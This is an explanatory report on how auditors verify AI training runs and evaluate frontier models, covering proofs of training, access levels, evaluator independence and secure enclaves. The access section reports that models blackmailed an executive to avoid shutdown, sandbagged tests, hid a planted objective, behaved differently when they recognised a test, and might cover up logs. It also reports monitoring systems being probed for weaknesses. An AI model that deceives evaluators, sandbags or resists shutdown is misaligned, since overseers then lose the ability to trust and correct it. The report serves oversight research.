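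Chips round the result of every calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but they split long sums into parts, and *DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of addition can vary with the workload, the software and the type of chip.

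These differences build up over a long run. Over a few steps from a known checkpoint they remain small, according to *SciCheck* (2026), so an auditor can accept any result within a set tolerance. A cheater could exploit that tolerance, since a small change to the weights might be enough to plant a backdoor.

One remedy is to make training exactly repeatable. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) did this across three types of Nvidia chip by calculating with extra digits, rounding the results and sharing a record of the rounding decisions, but its largest model had only 117 million parameters. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports exact repeatability for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, which reduced speed by 1.6–8.2%. Larger models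 remain a problem because one common way of splitting a model among chips requires them to exchange data constantly, and the existing repeatable settings cut the speed of that exchange by 64–89%.

Other researchers accept some mismatch but measure it more precisely. *TAO* (2025) sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, based on theoretical limits and measured errors. If two parties still disagree, the method narrows the dispute down to a single operation, which takes little computation to check. *Hawkeye* (2026) aims to reproduce the rounding of Nvidia's chips, which depends on details that the company doesn't fully document.

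### Checking every update

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) check much smaller pieces of training. Their software signs a record of every weight update, including a hash of the data and a compressed fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also replays about 1% of the updates, chosen at random, during training.

Checking training in smaller pieces makes extra data harder to hide. If each update uses 15 million tokens, the 1.5 billion tokens in one of the segments above would fill 100 updates. Replaying 1% of all updates would have a 63% chance of catching at least one of those 100. The 300 reruns that had a 3% chance would use three times as much computation. In the experiments, the method detected added data far more reliably than the earlier statistical tests. For a model with 2 billion parameters, split between two chips, the method lengthened training by at most 19%.

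However, the recording software runs on the developer's own machine, where the developer could try to tamper with it. Liu and Sharma scramble the software's code and assume that the developer can't forge, copy or alter it. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard of research models, one of their intended uses. A regulator should be more sceptical, because researchers have often broken hardware designed to resist the same kind of tampering.

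### Data that does not exist yet

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. The defence based on data order therefore fails, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. This gap is serious because developers now use so much computation for reinforcement learning.

A developer could still commit to the tasks, the scoring program and the random numbers that the model uses to pick its words. An auditor could then try to regenerate the text and repeat the updates. But a tiny rounding difference can make the model pick a different word, and everything it writes after that may differ. Exactly repeatable computation would therefore help even more here than in ordinary training.

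### Who sees the secrets?

The version of the scheme Choi and colleagues tested gives the auditor the training data, weights and code, which no leading developer would willingly hand over. Shavit's trusted cluster is meant to avoid this by revealing to the auditor only whether each check passed. The two sides would have to agree on the cluster's hardware and guard it together. The cluster would also need chips similar to the developer's, which could be hard to get if the developer designs its own.

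*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, builds on the same idea. Devices on the network record what the chips send each other, and isolated machines then check random samples against records the developer committed to in advance. The paper keeps zero-knowledge proofs as a second option in case they mature.

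### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof of training shows that a developer trained a model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing anything else about the model or the data (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025, *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*). The auditor checks the proof with a program, often within seconds, and doesn't need a trusted cluster or a trusted chip maker.

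Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe the main parts of such a proof. The developer commits to the weights and data, then expresses the training step as a huge set of equations about whole numbers. Most of the equations are long sums that come from multiplying tables of numbers. A technique called sumcheck lets the auditor check such a sum without adding it up. In each round she sends a random number, and the developer must give an answer consistent with its earlier ones. A false total will almost certainly lead to a contradiction. Each round halves the number of terms, so a billion terms take about 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the developer proves that each pair of input and output it used appears in an agreed table.

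The largest models for which anyone has proved a training step have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, but only for a light form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, each step takes 122–249 seconds to prove, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself, according to Xia and colleagues. Proofs of training that updates all of a model's weights have covered only far smaller models. *zkDL* (2023) proves each update in less than a second, but for a network with 10 million parameters.

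If a proof takes 1,000 times as much computation as the training itself, proving the 65-day training run in the earlier example would occupy the same 16,000 chips for 178 years. The actual multiple is probably higher, since Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate of about 500,000 for existing methods. One reason proofs take so much computation is that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while some proof systems use numbers about 256 bits long. The proof also has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model, these results and other working data add up to about 2.9 terabytes.

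Existing proofs also cover a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while chips use rounded decimals in real training. The computation that the proofs verify therefore differs slightly from the one that produced the weights.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid both problems by having the developer prove only random samples. The developer would hash the intermediate results at every step, and a device on the network would independently record what the chips sent each other. The auditor would then pick a step and about 4,600 numbers from a table of results. The developer would have to prove that the chips calculated those numbers correctly, using the chips' own rounding rules. If 1% of the table were wrong, the chance of missing it would be about one in 100 million trillion. The sampling problem remains for steps the auditor does not pick.

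The design could also help enforce compute thresholds. The developer would commit to a maximum number of FLOPs before training, and each proof would include a running total that must stay below that maximum.

This is still a blueprint. Its designers expect it to make training about 2–10% slower or more expensive. In June 2026, they estimated that a proof of concept would take about three years. They list 13 unsolved problems and consider proving the backward pass the riskiest. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models or training in several data centres, so it would miss much of what leading developers do today.

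Proving something about the finished model instead takes less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, then proves the model's loss on that text. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. Despite the "proof of training" in its name, the method does not show how the developer trained the model. It could let an auditor run a membership test without seeing the weights, but the result would be no more reliable than the test itself.

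### Evidence from outside the developer's records

Even a perfect proof about one model would not show that the developer had trained no others, perhaps on undeclared chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, therefore combine checks on declared work with ways to find undeclared work. They propose six layers of verification for treaties on AI development that uses thousands of chips for months:

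| Layer | What it contributes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Logs of what each chip did | Untrusted suppliers; some older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Copies of the data that chips exchange, to compare with the declared work | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | An estimate of total computation, to compare with the declared total | Unsolved technical problems |
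| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff who know of a violation | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Staff interviews | Contradictions between people's accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Information from spies and intercepted messages | Hard for others to confirm |

Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. The technical layers are not yet fully developed, and a determined state could probably evade them today. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so a domestic regulator could start with those.

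Physical inspections support the technical layers. In Shavit's scheme, an inspector checks a chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A developer that does not want inspectors in its data centre can send the chip to a neutral site instead. Shavit estimated that, with ten million AI chips in the world, about 232 inspectors could give a 90% chance of detecting a 10^25 FLOP training run within a month of its end. The number of inspectors needed would rise with the number of chips. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

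Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If three layers each miss 30% of violations and their failures are unrelated, only 2.7% of violations will get past all three. In practice, some failures would coincide. A small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme, and a flaw in the trusted cluster could undermine the analysis of both the network taps and the power readings.

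Staff may be the best source of information about small additions to the training data that reruns of randomly chosen segments miss. A developer could hide a pirated library in one segment by falsifying only a few records, but staff would have to download the books, convert them to text and add them to the training data. Any of them could report it, or give an interviewer an account that conflicts with a colleague's.

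## How much access does an auditor need?

Staff and training records can show how a developer built its model. A regulator also needs to know what the finished model can do and how it tends to behave, and an outside auditor usually starts by querying it. These queries can show that the model is able to break into a test network, but if it fails, it may still have the ability and need different queries to bring it out.

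More access gives an auditor more places to look. In one experiment, auditors with more access found a hidden objective that those with less access missed. But even an auditor who can inspect every weight cannot yet prove that a model has no hidden objective. In voluntary audits, the developer decides how much access the auditor gets.

### What each kind of access can answer

With black-box access, the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as token probabilities or the raw reasoning a model writes before answering. White-box access lets the auditor see and change all the weights. Separately, the developer may give the auditor access to its documents, staff and training records.

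| Access | A question it can answer | A question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can the model carry out this attack on a test network? | Does it have an objective that it hides during tests? |
| Grey-box | Did its reasoning mention that this might be a test? | What could it do after someone fine-tuned it? |
| White-box | How much fine-tuning removes its safeguards? | Did the developer ignore a warning about it? |
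| Documents | Did the developer run the tests it promised? | Would the model pass a test that nobody ran? |
| Staff | Did anyone object to the release? | Is there a problem that nobody has noticed? |
| Training records | When did a behaviour first appear, and did training reward it? | What will the model do in a situation unlike any in training? |

An auditor with white-box access to a model's weights and nothing else could study the model for a year without learning that the company's own monitors had raised an alarm about it.

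### What a clean test result shows

A single success proves that a model has an ability, but showing that a behaviour is rare takes many attempts. Suppose a model sabotages one in every 100,000 coding tasks. An auditor who gives it 1,000 tasks has a 1% chance of seeing any sabotage, and would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance. If the developer's own staff give the model ten million tasks, the company's logs will contain about 100 cases of sabotage.

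That calculation assumes the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is often false. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a chance to blackmail a fictional executive who was about to shut it down. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test. The model's statements don't reliably show what caused the difference, but a gap that large makes a good test score hard to interpret.

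Grey-box access can at least reveal the problem. Also in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 to stop taking covert actions against its instructions. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model had also become more likely to recognise a test, which may explain part of the fall. This was visible in its raw reasoning but not in its answers.

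### Experiments with planted secrets

The best-known comparison of access levels is an auditing game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a secret objective, which was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their flaws. Reward models score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 flaws, including a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on documents describing them. They then trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

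Four teams that did not know the objective had three days to find it. Three received the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model and had no training data, and it failed. The successful teams used a mixture of queries, searches of the training data and tools for interpreting the model's internals.

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) treats this result as support for looking inside models. The support is weaker than it seems, because the losing team lacked both the weights and the data, and four teams and one model are too few to show which mattered more. The training data also contained documents about the flaws the model was exploiting, and a real developer's data might not contain such an obvious clue.

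Access is also of little use without time and skill. Later in 2025, Anthropic had AI agents play the same game, using tools to query the model, search its data and examine its internals. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Today's agents are much stronger and might do better.

Deliberately hidden ability was harder to detect. In another game, reported in December 2025, researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a test than it could. One team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team queried the models, examined their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably identify the sandbagging ones. Querying failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

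Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance. This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. A regulator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can fine-tune every model before measuring it, whether or not it was sandbagging. This requires access to the weights, or a developer willing to do the fine-tuning for her.

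A more direct approach is to look for signs of deception inside the model. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it works. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers with a false-positive rate of 1%. If deception is very rare in real use, most flags will still be false. A probe can therefore help auditors choose which answers a person should read, but a flag alone is weak evidence of deception.

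### Looking earlier than the finished model

Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. Models can recognise tests. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. And many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover everywhere the model runs. Apollo adds that testing the final version could not have caught the 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

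METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, proposed a remedy on 14 October 2026 and has piloted it with Anthropic. Evaluators would get three things:

- transcripts of what models did inside the company, including during training;
- the ability to sample answers from intermediate versions of a model;
- a stated volume of queries, agreed in advance.

The transcripts let an evaluator look for rare behaviour among millions of real tasks instead of trying to provoke it. Intermediate checkpoints help her find the cause. If a model begins to cheat halfway through training, she can compare the checkpoints from before and after the change and examine what the training rewarded in between. By the end of training, the model may have learned to cheat less visibly. A fixed volume of queries matters because a developer could grant every other kind of access but allow too few queries to find anything.

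Transcripts are useful only if they are complete. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour and argued that developers should protect their logging tools as carefully as security-critical infrastructure.

OpenAI has since agreed to something similar for one training run. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms OpenAI announced in November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample from relevant checkpoints, read transcripts from training and testing, and see the monitors' records. Within those limits, METR chooses what to investigate.

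Some evaluators now have far more access than they did a few years ago. METR once asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, because it had lacked the access to evaluate them properly and had no right to share its findings outside the companies. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

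Some of the most concrete findings have come from attacking the systems around a model. A METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result. Testing the models alone would not have revealed these weaknesses.

### Can behavioural tests support what the law asks?

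Seth and Sankarapu argue that governments now ask for assurances that no amount of querying can provide. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Recent laws and guidelines call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and lacks catastrophic abilities.
2. Behavioural tests record only what the model outputs during the tests.
3. A model that hides an objective whenever someone tests it produces the same record as a model that has no such objective.
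4. A clean record therefore cannot verify that the objective is absent.

The third step is the important one, and it is sound. Suppose 10 out of 100 models have a hidden objective, and five of those 10 hide it in every test. A test that catches 80% of the other five will reject four models and pass 96, six of which have a hidden objective, so the share of bad models falls from 10% to about 6%. Even a test that caught all five would pass 95 models, including the five that always hide their objective, so improving the test can't bring the share below about 5%. Auditors also can't tell from the test how many models are hiding an objective.

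So behavioural tests provide evidence that a model lacks an ability, but only up to a limit that nobody knows. Seth and Sankarapu accept that these tests are enough to show that a model has an ability, and to measure bias or robustness.

Their first step is more doubtful. They examined 21 laws, guidelines and company frameworks but checked only four against the original text. One of the four, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, requires developers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not require proof that a model has no hidden objective. A developer can comply by carrying out these duties properly, and an auditor can check much of that from documents, incident records and some internal access.

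An auditor can find some mistakes in a developer's risk report without access to the model's weights. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, along with some non-public material, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Among other flaws, the report relied on a staff survey with too small a sample.

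Internal data mattered in the next review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the August report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought these models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. It based that judgement mostly on evidence about the progress of the company's research, which no test of a model's answers would have measured.

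Documents and partial access therefore seem sufficient for duties about what a developer must do, and often for duties about what a model can do. They are not enough to establish what a model will never do. White-box access does not currently fill that gap either. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that interpretability is too immature to fill it alone, and propose a trial in which a developer backs up a specific claim with three kinds of internal evidence:

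- a linear probe that predicts when the model will behave as claimed, with an AUC of at least 0.95;
- an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones produce the behaviour;
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training created the signal.

The auditor would reproduce all three kinds of evidence inside a trusted execution environment, using a fixed amount of computation, and publish the result even if the attempt failed. All three together should be harder to fake than any one alone. A single kind of evidence could mislead because, for example, a probe might respond to something that merely accompanies the behaviour, or a developer could train a model to produce a reassuring signal.

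The trial would be worth running, but it only tests claims about visible behaviour in a defined setting, such as "this model reliably refuses requests for help with bioweapons". The claim that a model has no hidden objectives is too vague for the trial, even though such claims are the reason for proposing it. If the trial fails, Seth and Sankarapu want governments to narrow the claims they ask developers to support. Governments could do this now by asking developers what they tested, what they found and what would limit the damage if the tests were wrong.

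Developers could help by making claims precise enough to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that talk of "auditing" is premature while companies do not make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) suggests four, all about whether a model tries to undermine its developer's control:

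| Claim | Where an auditor could look |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward it | Training data and records of what the training rewarded |
| Strong tests do not bring it out | The model and its checkpoints |
| It never happened in internal use | Transcripts and monitoring records |
| Someone would detect the reasoning behind it | The model's raw reasoning and the monitors |

An auditor could disprove any of these claims with a single clear example, but proving them would be much harder, especially the third, which covers everything the model has ever done inside the company.

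### Who pays, and who decides what to publish

An auditor with excellent access may still be reluctant to criticise a client. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but it pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Until such funding exists, a developer can choose its auditor, set the fee and decline to renew the contract.

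METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study of how much AI is speeding up research there, but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR raised around $71 million in commitments over six months of 2026, so it can do without audit fees, but it still needs AI companies' permission to see their models. A company that disliked its findings could withdraw that permission.

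Publication rules have varied between reviews, even those involving the same two organisations, METR and Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that newer terms give six METR staff desks and employee-like access, and that Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. It can still redact confidential information.

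METR's team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and describe what was missing. But readers have to trust METR's judgement, because they cannot check most of the evidence behind it.

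Apollo's agreement with OpenAI also allows redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement. This right places little burden on a developer and helps readers learn from what an evaluation leaves out. If an evaluator reports that it was refused the monitoring records, for example, a regulator knows to ask for them.

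With common rules, evaluators would not have to negotiate all this each time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that no standards yet exist for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report. But METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a more general standard, AEF-1, which METR staff contributed to and which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations.

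### May staff speak to evaluators?

Staff can tell an evaluator which records to ask for, but only if they feel safe doing so. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

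The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. All three feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without seeing the investigation and the messages. Either way, an employee who has read about the case may hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. Written rules on who may discuss what with evaluators would protect staff who follow them and make real breaches easier to identify.

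OpenAI's terms for Apollo, announced the following month, also bar Apollo from publishing information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a say over whether Apollo can publish what employees tell it, which is the evidence OpenAI controls least. Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

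### Legal powers and voluntary access

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's invitation. It can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk.

| | The Commission's powers | Voluntary arrangements in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | The Commission, which can appoint independent experts | The developer |
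| Access | The model, through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code; documents on request | Whatever the two sides agree, which can include checkpoints, training transcripts and staff |
| If the developer refuses | A fine | Bad publicity |
| Publication | The Commission decides, but must protect trade secrets | The evaluator publishes, subject to redactions |

On paper, the Commission's position is much stronger, since it can demand source code. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore wrong about the Commission when they write that verifiers under current law have only behavioural access. Their ratings are also based on what outside evaluators could routinely obtain in 2024 and 2025, before METR and Apollo began working in developers' offices.

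In practice, the voluntary evaluators now see more than the Commission does. They can follow a training run as it happens and ask an engineer what a strange result means, while the Commission began in August 2026 with written requests for information. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not define it in practical terms. The Commission could define it by asking for the transcripts, checkpoints and query volumes that METR has proposed.

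The Commission would also need people with the expertise to carry out evaluations. The AI Office is short of staff, and few organisations have experience of this work. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, but it also receives free access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. If the Commission appointed METR to examine one of those companies, METR would be evaluating a company whose goodwill it needs for the rest of its research.

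## How can auditors examine a model without leaking it?

An auditor with deep access to a model could copy it, and a developer that hosts an audit could copy the auditor's test. Both sides therefore withhold information, which makes audits shallower and their results harder to trust. The most promising remedy is a joint enclave, a trusted execution environment (TEE) that both sides load with their secrets and neither can look into. It worked on a small commercial model in 2026, although the auditors had to trust the developer more than the design intends. Even a perfect enclave has to release a result, which reveals some information about the secrets inside.

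### The two secrets

The weights are the developer's most valuable secret. They are expensive to produce, and a thief could run them without any of the developer's safeguards. The developer must also protect its training data and its users' conversations.

The auditor wants to keep her test questions secret, because a model that has trained on them can score well without having the ability they measure. Suppose a model can answer 60% of new questions on a subject, but 200 of the 1,000 test questions have leaked into its training data and it gets all of those right. It will score 68%. If requests from a safety test leak, a model might learn to refuse them but still comply when someone words them differently.

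An auditor's test questions can leak into a model's training data without anyone cheating. If she sends them through the developer's ordinary interface, they arrive as plain text, and a copy may stay in logs that staff later use for training. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to keep the questions, and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says such promises have long kept outside tests confidential. However, Isaac, Messing and Lum all work at Google, and an auditor has no good way to check whether a developer has kept its promise.

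### Four ways to share a model

| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the auditor learns | Main cost | Depth of analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure room at the developer's site | Probably the questions, since it owns the computers | Anything the developer puts in the room | Travel, supervision, checking notes | Greatest, can include the weights |
| Interface to selected internals | The questions and the analysis | The internals that the interface returns | Building the interface | Moderate |
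| Joint enclave | The code it approves, and the result if both sides agree | The approved result | Legal agreements and code review | Whatever both sides approve in advance |
| Encrypted computation | The length of the questions, but not their content | The model's answers | Minutes of computing per token | Short tests of small models |

An auditor can examine the model in a secure room, on computers with no outside connection, and take away only notes that someone has checked. Britain used a similar arrangement for Huawei's network equipment. From 2010, a centre in Oxfordshire examined the company's source code, but in 2018 its oversight board warned that the centre could not confirm that this code matched the software running in British networks.

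The host also controls the auditor's work. In 2024, lawyers for the *New York Times* searched OpenAI's training data on virtual machines that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's engineers erased the search data on one of them, apparently by accident, and the lawyers had to redo much of the work.

A research interface lets an auditor work remotely and run tests, such as the linear probes that Seth and Sankarapu recommend, without holding a copy of the weights. But internals can reveal more than the developer expects. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20, using only token probabilities from the company's public interface. Returning a probe's score is safer than returning the activations behind it. The layers of Llama 3.1 405B together output about two million numbers per token,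 which a probe can reduce to one.

### One audit in a joint enclave

As described earlier, a TEE can run an agreed test on secret weights and secret questions. Real audits are harder because some of the code is secret too. The software that runs a commercial model contains trade secrets, and an auditor may not want to reveal how she scores the answers.

OpenMined, a non-profit, makes a program called PySyft that deals with this. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure, which would go like this for an auditor who wants to know how often a model helps with dangerous requests:

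1. The two sides agree on the question and on who will receive the result.
2. One of them rents a server with a TEE and starts PySyft on it. Renting the server brings only one special power, which is to switch it off.
3. Both sides request an attestation and check that the server is running the expected software.
4. The developer can upload a mock model, a fake that accepts the same inputs as the real one. The auditor uses it to write and debug her program.
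5. Each side uploads its real files and code through an encrypted connection. It may black out parts of the code.
6. Each side reads what it can see of the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends out the result, and shuts down.

The blacked-out code in step 5 could contain an instruction to send the test questions to the developer. To prevent this, a checking program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these can send data out of the enclave. This works because the functions come from public software, and only the way the developer combines them is secret.

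### What the pilots tested, and what fell short

OpenMined first tried the idea in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used GPT-2, an openly available model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset as stand-ins for the real secrets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes with everyone on one call, including 71 seconds for the transfer and computation. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which a developer would normally want to hide.

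In 2026, Google DeepMind put a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, into an enclave on a single H100. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, tested it with questions about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards. The questions came from a reserve that the benchmark consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute asked its own secret questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers.

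The pilot tested the method more than it tested Gemini, and the technical report gives no scores. The pilot also fell short of the design. Gemini's software uses proprietary functions that would have taken too much work to replace, so the auditors could not inspect all the code or restrict it to the agreed list. AVERI knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders could not rebuild an identical copy of the operating system to check its hash, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

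These gaps matter more in combination. Trask and colleagues argue that an enclave's contents stay secret unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, though the physical attacks described earlier may not require the chip maker's help. In this audit, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the server, so the auditors were relying on the company they were testing. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but a regulator would do better to use another company's cloud and an independent verifier, if the developer will trust that cloud with its weights.

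Both pilot reports cite a computing slowdown of less than 5%, which looks optimistic. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used the same type of machine as the Gemini pilot and found that two open models produced 17.7% and 21.1% more tokens per second with the protection off. Even so, according to Trask and colleagues, legal agreements and code review now slow an audit down more than the hardware does. The US standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on such evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

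### Results that outsiders can check

An enclave can also let people who took no part in the audit check its result. In *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the enclave releases a single overall result and publishes a signed record, of the kind described earlier, in a public log. This would prevent a developer from later attaching the score to a different model, or an auditor from quietly changing the test.

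The prototype ran a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on ordinary processors, because the enclaves it used did not support AI chips. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an unprotected AI chip. The team also had to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed one, so its attested score only approximates the original's.

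Newer hardware removes most of this overhead. In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) produced similar records on an H100. Hashing the files and signing the record made the same general-knowledge test take 1–2.5% longer when the questions fitted in protected memory, and 8–11% longer when the program had to read them from disk. These figures exclude the overhead of the TEE itself, and the method does not protect against physical attacks. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends the idea to funding decisions, where a rejected applicant or an appeal board might want to check how a model judged a proposal.

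### Working on encrypted questions

Cryptography can hide an auditor's questions without a trusted chip. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a share of every secret number, and a share is meaningless by itself. For example, the auditor might split 7 into 52 and −45 and send each part to a different computer. To add two secret numbers, each computer adds its own shares, but more complicated functions require the computers to exchange many messages. Homomorphic encryption avoids most of these messages. The auditor encrypts her question in a way that allows arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, the developer runs the model on them, and only the auditor can decrypt the answer.

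*From Models to Services* (2026) rates these methods as giving the strongest guarantees of any it covers, but they are extremely slow. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) examined 62 systems and found none that had handled a model with more than about 13 billion parameters. It estimates that a 70-billion-parameter model would need minutes to hours for each token.

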